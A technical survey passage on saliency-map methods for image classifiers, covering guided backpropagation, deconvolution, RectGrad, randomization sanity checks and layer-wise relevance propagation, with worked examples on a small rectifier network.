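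The deconvolution maps hardly reflected this difference. Across the two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%. The other methods, including two forms of relevance propagation, did about equally badly, so rectification alone cannot be the cause. But deconvolution behaved much like an edge detector. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, the deconvolution maps still highlighted the watermark, while those of several other methods gave it less importance.

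## Guided backpropagation: mask and rectified signal together

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a rectifier only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. If the signal R arrives at a unit with pre-activation z, the rule passes on

R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0].

The factor 1[z > 0] is the indicator mask of gradient backpropagation, and 1[R > 0] is the rectification of deconvolution.

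Springenberg and colleagues combined the mask and the rectified signal because their network had no max-pooling. To find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary, they had replaced each pooling layer with a convolution whose filter moves two pixels at a time. Their network misclassified 41.2% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 40.7% for the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which had about six times as many parameters.

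Deconvolution had failed on the higher layers without switches, so Springenberg and colleagues restored the masks, which, like the switches, carry information about the image. They kept the rectification of the backward signal because a unit with a negative signal lowers the activation being visualized. They called the method "guided" because they saw the sign of the signal from the higher layers as extra guidance for ordinary backpropagation.

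"Striving for Simplicity" compared the methods by adding 2×2 max-pooling to the trained network, which supplied switches. Guided backpropagation gave equally clear pictures with and without the switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because the network had been trained without pooling, the test may have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so the paper repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. This evidence is visual, and a clean picture can still highlight the wrong features.

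### The rule in the example network

At (2, 1), the signal from f to the three hidden units is (1, −1, 2). Unit h2 is active but has a negative signal, and h3 has a positive signal but is inactive. Only h1 meets both conditions, so the signal becomes (1, 0, 0). The weights from x1 and x2 to h1 are both 1, so the map for f is (1, 1).

The correct map is (0, 2). Without the signal at h2, nothing cancels the +1 that reaches x1 through h1, so x1 gets a score of 1 even though the output does not depend on it. The score of x2 drops from 2 to 1. Multiplying the resulting map, (1, 1), by the input gives (2, 1), which adds up to 3 instead of f = 2.

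For g, both active units have positive signals, so the guided map (2, 0) is correct. The correct maps for f and g are at right angles to each other, but the guided maps are only 45 degrees apart, so guided backpropagation loses some class sensitivity even in this small network.

Unlike the deconvolution map, the guided map depends on the input, through the masks:

| Region | Active units | Gradient of f | Guided map for f |
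|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 0 | h1, h2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 > 0 | h1, h3 | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 < 0 | h2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 < 0 | h3 | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |

The guided map matches the gradient wherever no active unit has a negative signal. In the third region, the only active unit lowers f, so the map is blank even though both inputs affect the score.

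### Implementation

Captum implements guided backpropagation and deconvolution with the same code, changing only one setting. It uses a PyTorch hook, a function attached to a module of a network that can replace the gradient passing backward through that module. For deconvolution, the hook applies a rectifier to the gradient arriving from the layer above, which gives max(0, R). For guided backpropagation, it applies the rectifier after PyTorch has multiplied that gradient by the mask, which gives max(0, R · 1[z > 0]). Both methods otherwise use ordinary backpropagation.

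Captum attaches hooks only to modules of the class torch.nn.ReLU. Many programs call the rectifier as a function instead, and Captum does not override the gradients correctly in that case, according to its documentation. Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU have their own classes, so they get no hook either.

In a network without any ReLU module, Captum therefore sets no hooks and returns the ordinary gradient, whether the user asked for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. It raises no error, and it still prints its usual notice about setting hooks on ReLU activations because the notice comes before the search for modules. If a network uses ReLU modules in some layers and function calls in others, Captum applies the requested rule at the modules and the ordinary gradient rule at the function calls. A user can detect a complete failure by checking whether the map is identical to the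 ordinary gradient.

### RectGrad: a threshold on activation times signal

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general rule called Rectified Gradient (RectGrad). They argued that gradient maps are noisy because networks pass irrelevant features forward through their rectifiers. To demonstrate this, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10×10 patch of random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, yet the trained network's gradient maps still had nonzero scores there. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful, but the derivatives may be correct, because a network can react to pixels that do not help it classify.

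RectGrad multiplies each unit's activation a by the signal R and passes the signal back only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

R · 1[a · R > τ].

At the input, it multiplies the signal by the input values and sets negative products to zero.

An activation is never negative, so a · R is positive exactly when the unit is active and the signal is positive. With τ = 0, the rule is therefore guided backpropagation, and the finished map is guided backpropagation times input, without the negative scores. Kim and colleagues obtain deconvolution, which ignores the activation, from the same rule by adding a small positive number ε to every activation, so that (a + ε) · R has the same sign as R even at an inactive unit.

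In the example network at (2, 1), the products for f are 3 at h1, −1 at h2 and 0 at h3. Different thresholds give these maps before the final step:

| Threshold | Units that pass | Map for f |
|---|---|---|
| τ < −1 | h1, h2, h3 | (−2, 4) |
| −1 ≤ τ < 0 | h1, h3 | (−1, 3) |
| 0 ≤ τ < 3 | h1 | (1, 1) |
| τ ≥ 3 | none | (0, 0) |

No threshold gives the correct map, because h1 and h2 would have to pass but not h3, and h2 has the lowest product of the three. For thresholds from 0 up to 3, the final step turns the map into (2, 1), so x1 gets twice the score of x2.

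Kim and colleagues set the threshold separately in each layer, at a chosen percentile of the products, and tried different percentiles on photographs of a butterfly. At the 0th percentile, the threshold is the lowest product in the layer, so almost every signal passes, including those at inactive units, and the maps were incomprehensible. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed and looked like guided backpropagation times input. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero over this range. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above the 95th, mainly the spots on its wings. They used the 98th percentile for their comparisons with other methods. This threshold makes the map sparse and still blocks every negative signal.

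### Why guided maps look like the image

Guided maps usually show the outlines of objects clearly. Nie and colleagues explain this by proving that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image from an untrained network with random weights.

Their proof uses a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a rectifier and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. Consider one patch y of the image and one filter w. The filter's unit is active if w · y > 0, and the signal that reaches it is the weight v from this unit to the class score. Guided backpropagation sends back

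max(0, v) · w · 1[w · y > 0].

The map adds up these terms over all filters and places the sum at the position of the patch. If there are many filters, the sum is close to N times the average term. Since v and w are independent, this average is the product of two separate averages:

- The average of max(0, v) is c/√(2π), which is positive.
- The average of w · 1[w · y > 0] is a vector of length c/√(2π) that points in the direction of y. The mask keeps only filters that point to the same side as the patch. They are spread evenly around the direction of y, so their components in all other directions cancel.

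The average term is therefore

(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

a rescaled copy of the patch. The copies overlap and add up to approximately the original image, provided that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖ and one ignores the borders. The chosen class has no effect on the result.

The recovery needs both the rectification and the mask. The gradient does not rectify v, and deconvolution does not mask w. Because v and w both average zero, both methods produce noise in this network. Deconvolution needs max-pooling switches to make up for the missing mask.

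A similar effect occurs in the example network, which has neither random weights nor many filters. At (2, 1), the active units have first-layer weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every guided map is a sum of these two vectors with nonnegative weights, so the score of x1 is always at least as large as the absolute value of the score of x2. This ranking matches the input, where x1 is larger, and it holds for any output that uses these hidden units, including f, which depends only on x2.

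#### Local connections and depth

The number of filters needed for a good recovery grows with the number of weights in each filter. Convolutional networks have small filters, so a realistic number is enough. Nie and colleagues estimate that 3×3×3 filters need at most on the order of a thousand for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit has a weight for every colour channel of every pixel. Guided backpropagation gave only noise with 4,096 hidden units and a full-size photograph. Even after they shrank the image to 64×64 pixels, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

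Depth matters much less, because in a deep network with wide layers and random weights, the signal that reaches the first hidden layer is again approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so the same argument applies. In a randomly initialized VGG-16, guided backpropagation recovered fine details of a cat photograph.

The theory is less exact for trained networks, whose filters respond only to some patches, such as those that contain edges. Patches that activate no filter disappear from the map, so Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. They also argue that all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 give almost the same guided map, which would make the sum independent of the class. Their evidence is that the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units have very similar histograms. This is weak evidence, because two units can have similar histograms even if their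 weights are arranged differently.

#### Experiments on class sensitivity

The experiments provide better support. In the trained network, the average distance between maps for two random classes was slightly smaller with guided backpropagation than even with deconvolution. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same.

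A large change does not prove that a map contains useful information about the class, because the gradient maps of a random, untrained network also differ greatly between classes. But a map that barely changes cannot explain why the network now classifies the image as a fur hat.

Nie and colleagues also combined trained and random layers. With trained convolutional layers, the guided map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing a layer in the last convolutional block left it clean. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what the network has learned, but mostly in the early filters and hardly at all in the layers that turn features into class scores.

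Kim and colleagues argued that this theory does not apply to RectGrad, because the product of activation and signal is not Gaussian and the threshold differs between layers. However, in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved a similar recovery result that covers RectGrad and needs weaker assumptions about the weights.

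### Randomizing weights and labels

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, mainly on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they divided into 17 blocks. In cascading randomization, they randomized the weights of the top block, then those of the next block, and continued down to the input, comparing the new map with the original after each step. In a separate test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

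Adebayo and colleagues' measures of similarity included the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches in two images.

The gradient map and the Grad-CAM map both changed during cascading randomization. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. The guided map showed no change in any of the networks, even after all weights were random. Randomizing single layers also left it almost unchanged. This result is stronger than that of Nie and colleagues, whose guided maps lost background detail when the network was trained. Still, image recovery explains why a random network produces a convincing map.

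Gradient×Input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the input, both multiply by the input, so their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph after several blocks had been randomized. But the signs in the maps came from the weights, and the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, a change that maps without signs would have hidden.

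Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of those labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so it had learned no real connection between digits and labels. The guided map for a handwritten 0 changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily take it for a reasonable explanation.

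"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the guided maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, and found them strikingly similar. Part of the resemblance comes from convolution itself. In a network with one 3×3 filter, a rectifier and a sum over all positions, the plain gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. Uniform areas of the image have the same pattern of active units everywhere, while edges have different patterns, so even the plain gradient highlights edges in this network.

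### Objections to the tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a different test favours guided backpropagation. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with a blurred copy and measured how quickly the class probability fell. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, the probability fell faster with guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation than with the gradient, Gradient×Input or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation was thus better at finding pixels that matter to the network, although it did poorly when Binder and colleagues randomized the weights.

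They give two reasons for the disagreement. One is that the randomization test favors noisy maps. SSIM is low when two maps have no covariance, and a map of random numbers has no covariance with any other map. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch means and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. An uninformative map therefore gets an excellent score, and the noise in gradient maps helps the gradient method pass the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) suggests that random weights may also make a network less smooth and add noise to its gradients.

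The other reason is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact at first. If these layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can either, so a correct map should ignore the grass both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the combined contribution of the large activations is positive, the small ones have at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Skip connections preserve even more. Randomizing a single layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer.

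Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the weights change. They object to ranking methods by the amount of change, and recommend the test only for checking whether the weights affect the explanation at all. They also point out that nobody would use a partly random network. Their own test has a similar problem, since a partly blurred photograph is not a realistic image.

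These objections lower confidence in the gradient more than they defend guided backpropagation. Noise explains why a method passes too easily, but not why the guided map stays the same. The lower layers that are still trained explain why the maps look similar in the early steps, but Adebayo and colleagues continued until every layer was random. The occlusion result is also compatible with image recovery. Trained filters remove much of the background, so the map's highest values fall on edges and objects, and blurring these lowers the score of the correct class. A map can produce this result without separating the evidence for one class from the evidence for another.

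Another objection concerns the choice of task. An ImageNet photograph usually has one main object, and a map that shows its outline looks right for almost any network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) combined two objects in each image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer either method. Their result is consistent with the finding that the guided map depends on trained convolutional filters, which can learn to ignore an object that never affects the label.

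### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Randomization tests remain in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes parameter randomization as a measure of fidelity to the model. Sarpong and Commey still list guided backpropagation and deconvolution as failing the test. They consider the result one of the strongest criticisms of guided backpropagation, and the objections of Binder and colleagues have not overturned it. Researchers now disagree mainly about how to carry out the test and how much its scores mean. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, cites the objections of Binder and colleagues but still randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 as an additional diagnostic.

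The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion of a randomization test. In a test reported in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer's explanation maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963. But the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they emphasize different places.

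Similar maps can also result from different computations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and relevance propagation as collections of weighted paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between these collections instead of between the maps. In cascading randomization, this distance separated trained from random networks even where the maps stayed similar. The backward pass can therefore depend on the weights even when the map hardly changes, but a user who sees only the map cannot tell whether it does.

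Applied work often uses the test in its original form. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies it to a network that detects diseases on apple leaves. Randomizing the classifier at the top reduced the rank correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM, but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were also randomized. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because much of its map reflects low-level image structure. By Binder and colleagues' argument, we should expect some of this similarity, since the lower layers were still trained when the correlation was high.

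## Relevance propagation: passing the rectifier unchanged

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the backward signal through a rectifier unchanged, whatever the sign of the signal and whether or not the unit was active. Samek and colleagues describe this step as ignoring the rectification. LRP changes the signal only in the weighted layers, where each unit divides its relevance among the units below it.

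### Dividing up the score

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) aims to write a classifier's score as a sum of signed contributions, one per pixel. In this setup, a score of zero means that the classifier is completely undecided, so the contributions explain why the score differs from zero.

Relevance moves down the network in messages. Each unit j sends a message Rᵢ←ⱼ to every unit i that feeds into it, and the messages must meet two conditions:

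- The messages that a unit sends add up to its relevance: Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ.
- A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives: Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.

Since the pass starts with the score, the relevance in each layer, down to the input, adds up to the score, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, in which the current that enters a node must also leave it.

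Bach and colleagues define LRP by these conditions, not by one formula, so several rules for the messages qualify.

### Rules for the weighted layers

Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

A lower unit that supplies half of the pre-activation gets half of the relevance. If a contribution has the opposite sign to zⱼ, its message has the opposite sign to Rⱼ, and the other messages add up to more than Rⱼ so that the total is still Rⱼ. This becomes a problem when the contributions nearly cancel, because the messages become much larger than Rⱼ. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 produces messages of 100 and −99.

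The ε rule prevents this by adding a small positive number to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

With ε = 1, the messages in the example shrink to about 9.1 and −9, but they now add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. A larger ε makes the messages more stable but loses more relevance.

The αβ rule keeps the messages bounded without this loss, by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

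Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to unit j. zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are the corresponding quantities for negative contributions. The terms in each denominator all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives the rule called LRP-α2β1, and the messages in the example are then 2 and −1. Bach and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so in their notation this rule has α = 2 and β = −1.

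The parameter β determines how much relevance goes to units that lower unit j's activation. Montavon and colleagues call this share "counter-relevance". Setting β = 0 removes it and gives the positive-only rule. They recommend LRP-α2β1 when a user needs negative relevance or when positive-only maps are too diffuse, and report that the ε rule has worked well for classifying text.

Researchers also combine rules within one network. For classifiers of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

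### LRP-0 in the example network

At (2, 1), h1 contributes 3 to the score, h2 contributes −1 and h3 contributes 0, so f = 2. LRP-0 multiplies each contribution by Rⱼ/zⱼ = 2/2 = 1, so the hidden relevances are (3, −1, 0).

Unit h1 has a pre-activation of 3, of which x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 1. Unit h2 has a pre-activation of 1, with contributions of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2. These proportions determine the messages to the inputs:

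| Unit | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | (2/3) · 3 = 2 | (1/3) · 3 = 1 |
| h2 | −1 | (2/1) · (−1) = −2 | (−1/1) · (−1) = 1 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The map for f is (0, 2), which is correct and adds up to the score. For g, the hidden relevances are (3, 1, 0) and the map is (4, 0), which is also correct.

### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

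Both maps equal the gradient times the input, since (0, 2) times (2, 1) gives (0, 2) and (2, 0) times (2, 1) gives (4, 0). The equality holds for every network whose only nonlinearities are rectifiers, provided zⱼ includes the bias.

The proof works downward from the output. Let Gⱼ be the derivative of the score with respect to the activation of unit j. The claim is that Rⱼ = aⱼGⱼ at every unit. At the output, the relevance is the score and the derivative is 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds for all units j in one layer. For a unit i in the layer below, LRP-0 gives

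Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼGⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · Gⱼ.

For a rectifier, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if zⱼ is positive and 0 if zⱼ is negative, which is the indicator mask. The sum is therefore the chain rule for Gᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢGᵢ. Repeating the step down to the input gives the input times the gradient. A unit with zⱼ = 0 has no relevance, so it sends no messages. Max-pooling does not change the result if all relevance goes to the position of the maximum, because that position has the same activation as the pooled unit and a derivative of 1.

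Relevance propagation applies the identity rule at the rectifier, but inactive units are still masked. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the units above it, so it receives no relevance from them and its rectifier has nothing to block. This is why h3, which dominated the deconvolution map, drops out of the map for f.

Bach and colleagues point out that, once a unit's relevance is fixed, the way it divides this relevance does not depend on its activation function. The activation function still affects how much relevance the unit receives, because it determines the unit's activation.

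Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) were the first to show the equivalence, in *Not Just a Black Box*. They also noted a practical advantage of Gradient×Input, which gives the exact limit of the ε rule as ε goes to zero without dividing by small numbers. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) gave a proof by induction like the one above in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. Ancona and colleagues later extended the result to other activation functions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

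If the pass starts with a number other than the score, such as the class probability, the whole map is multiplied by a constant. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues therefore describes the two methods as equivalent up to scaling.

The equivalence weakens the contrast Bach and colleagues drew between LRP and derivative-based methods. Their formulas contain no derivatives, but in a rectifier network LRP-0 contains no information beyond the gradient and the input, and it jumps at kinks as the gradient does.

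*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves a more general version of this equivalence. Deep Taylor decomposition derives relevance rules by expanding each unit's relevance around a root point, a nearby set of lower activations. LRP-0 corresponds to a root point at zero. If the root points stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the relevance map is the gradient times the distance from the input to its root point, plus the relevance at that point. A rule derived this way can therefore avoid the equivalence only if its root points move with the activations. The paper notes that this conflicts with the purpose of deep Taylor decomposition, which was to find something more stable than the gradient.

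### What breaks the equivalence

#### A large ε

In the proof, the ε rule replaces the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ of an active unit with zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε). This factor is close to 1 when ε is much smaller than the pre-activation zⱼ and close to 0 when ε is much larger, so the rule weakens the signals of barely active units.

With ε = 1 in the example network, the factor is 3/4 at h1, 1/2 at h2 and 2/3 at the output. The rule weakens the path through h2 more than the path through h1, so the two paths from x1 to f no longer cancel. The map for f becomes (1/3, 5/6), which gives x1 relevance it should not have and adds up to only 7/6. Samek and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 in their 2015 comparison. With ε = 100, both inputs in the example network would get a relevance of about 0.0008, and nearly all of the score would be lost.

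#### Other activation functions

For an activation function φ, LRP-0 multiplies the signal by the gate ratio φ(z)/z, while the gradient uses the derivative φ′(z). Ancona and colleagues showed that replacing the derivative with this ratio in ordinary backpropagation, then multiplying the result by the input, gives LRP with a negligible ε. The two factors are equal for rectifiers but not in general. For tanh at z = 1, the ratio is 0.76, which is the average slope of tanh between 0 and 1, and the derivative is 0.42.

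If an activation function is not zero at z = 0, its gate ratio grows without bound as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid is about 0.5, so its gate ratio is about 50, although its derivative is only about 0.25. When Ancona and colleagues tested the ε rule on networks trained to classify handwritten digits, the maps for sigmoid and softplus activations concentrated on a few pixels and were not meaningful. GELU and SiLU are zero at z = 0, so their gate ratios stay bounded, but the ratios still differ from the derivatives.

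#### Relevance assigned to biases

The proof needs the bias bⱼ in the denominator. The messages to the lower units then add up to

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ),

and the bias takes the rest. Suppose a unit has contributions of 3 and 2, a bias of −1 and a relevance equal to its pre-activation, 4. The lower units get 3 and 2, which is 1 more than the unit had, and the bias gets −1. A positive bias would instead absorb some of the relevance.

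Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as the weight from an extra input whose value is always 1. The relevance then adds up exactly, but part of it belongs to inputs that do not appear in the map. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, found that LRP-0 assigned an average of 92% of the score to biases on VGG-16. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, LRP-0 assigns the whole score of 1 to the output bias and none to x. It therefore has the same weakness as the gradient when a unit saturates.

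Leaving the bias out of the denominator assigns all the relevance to the lower units. In the example with contributions of 3 and 2, they would receive 2.4 and 1.6 of the relevance of 4. Bach and colleagues instead suggest redistributing the bias's share among the lower units afterwards. Dividing that share equally would give 2.5 and 1.5. Both versions conserve relevance, but neither equals Gradient×Input.

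### LRP-α2β1 and missing signs

The equivalence fails for LRP-α2β1 even without biases. At the output f, h1 makes the only positive contribution and h2 the only negative one. The score is 2, so h1 gets 2 · 2 = 4 and h2 gets −1 · 2 = −2.

At h1, both inputs contribute positively, so the second term of the rule, which covers negative contributions, is 0/0. Implementations usually drop this term. *Playing the Network Backward* describes how they add ε to both denominators, which makes the term zero. The first term still has the factor α = 2, so h1 would receive a relevance of 4 and send out 8. The final map would be (4/3, 14/3), which adds up to 6 instead of 2. The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only at units that have contributions of both signs.

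Gibaru and Nyiri correct this with a fallback. If a unit has no negative contributions, it shares its whole relevance among the positive ones, without the factor α. If it has no positive contributions, it shares everything among the negative ones. With this fallback, the example gives:

| Unit | Relevance | Contributions of x1 and x2 | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 2 and 1 | 8/3 | 4/3 |
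| h2 | −2 | 2 and −1 | 2 · (−2) = −4 | −1 · (−2) = 2 |
| Total | 2 | | −4/3 | 10/3 |

The map for f is (−4/3, 10/3), while the correct map is (0, 2). The map for f adds up to 2, but x1 appears in it as evidence against f. The fallback changes the sign for x1 as well as the total, so two programs described as implementing LRP-α2β1 can differ on whether a feature counts for or against an output.

No contribution is positive at (1, −2), where only h2 is active and f = −3. The classical formula would send −1 · (−3) = 3 to h2, reversing the sign of the relevance. With the fallback, h2 gets −3.

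The error in the map for f comes from the output unit alone. Gibaru and Nyiri show that LRP-0 is itself an αβ rule whose weights differ from unit to unit. Its α is the sum of the positive contributions divided by the pre-activation, and its β is α − 1. At h2 these weights are 2 and 1, the same as in LRP-α2β1, and at h1 they are 1 and 0, which is the fallback. The rules differ only at the output f, where LRP-0 uses 1.5 and 0.5. For g, the output has only positive contributions, so the two rules agree everywhere and LRP-α2β1 gives the correct map, (4, 0).

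Fixed weights prevent the huge messages that LRP-0 can send when contributions nearly cancel, but they can still make total absolute relevance grow from layer to layer. A unit with contributions of both signs sends out twice its relevance with the same sign and once with the opposite sign, so the absolute values of its messages sum to three times that of its relevance. Over L such layers, the sum of absolute values could reach 3ᴸ times that of the score, while the signed sum stays the same.

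### What conservation guarantees

Because relevance is conserved, each number in the map is a part of the score and has the same unit. Summing the relevance over the three colour channels gives the relevance of a pixel, and summing over pixels gives the relevance of a region. Montavon and colleagues describe an analysis that compared the total relevance inside a box around the object with the total outside it, to measure how much a classifier relied on the background. Guided backpropagation does not allow this, because its maps do not add up to the score.

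Conservation does not determine how to divide the score. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that divides a linear classifier's score according to the absolute values of the contributions. At the output f, this would give h1 a relevance of 1.5 and h2 a relevance of 0.5. The total is correct, but h2 appears as evidence for f although it lowers f. They suggested also requiring that, where a unit's relevance and pre-activation are both positive, a larger positive contribution never gets a smaller message. LRP-0 and LRP-α2β1 both meet this condition, yet their maps for f differ.

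The negative score that LRP-α2β1 gives x1 matches the sign of that feature's effect on f, but does not measure the effect of removing it. Setting x1 to zero raises f from 2 to 3, because the input crosses the kink at x1 = x2. In this sense x1 counts against f, which the zero from LRP-0 misses. At (7, 1), removing x1 still raises f by 1, but its LRP-α2β1 relevance is −1/2 instead of −4/3.

No map could match every such test. Ancona and colleagues asked that the attributions for any set of features sum to the change in the score when those features are set to zero. In a network without biases, conservation guarantees this only for the removal of all features at once. They proved that the methods they studied, including the ε rule, meet the condition for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In the example network, removing x1 changes the score by +1, removing x2 changes it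 by −2, and removing both also changes it by −2, so one number per feature cannot reproduce all three changes.

Kindermans and colleagues raised a different objection to LRP-0, which they call the z-rule. The rule treats the whole input as signal, so noise in a pixel also gets a share of the score. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. Without noise, the LRP-0 maps were crisp, partly because blank pixels are zero and so get no relevance. The maps deteriorated as the noise increased, while the gradient maps stayed fairly stable. In a handwritten 4, the gradient also highlighted the gap at the top, where a stroke would turn the digit into a 9. LRP-0 gave almost no relevance to anything outside the digit.

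## The 2015 comparison: does a discontinuous rule make explanations local?

In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues argued that the rule at the rectifier determines what kind of features a saliency map shows. Gradient backpropagation multiplies the signal by an indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 when a pre-activation crosses zero, so they concluded that its backward mapping is discontinuous and "consequently strongly local". In their example of a photographed car, local features make this car look more or less like a car, and global features are all those that make up the car. Deconvolution uses max(0, R), which has no jump, and relevance propagation passes the signal through the rectifier unchanged. Samek and colleagues therefore expected both methods to capture more of the whole object.

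They also ran a large experiment, in which relevance propagation and deconvolution did better than the gradient. This result is consistent with the argument, but the methods differ in several other ways that could also explain it.

### The region-perturbation test

If a map ranks the regions of an image correctly, destroying the top-ranked regions should quickly lower the score of the class. To measure this, Samek and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9×9 pixels and sorted the regions by their scores in the map. They then replaced the regions with random pixel values, one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and ran the classifier again after each replacement. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements, their measure is

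AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]⟩,

where L is the number of replaced regions and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC is short for "area over the perturbation curve". A larger value means that the score fell faster. Only the order of the regions matters, so multiplying a map by a positive constant does not change the result.

The test used two existing, unmodified classifiers. One was the Caffe reference model, trained on ImageNet and tested on 5,040 ImageNet images. The other was a scene classifier trained on MIT Places and tested on 5,040 images from that dataset and 5,040 from SUN397, another scene dataset. Each map explained the network's predicted class, so the test needed no correct labels. The test replaced 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The baseline was a random order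 of regions.

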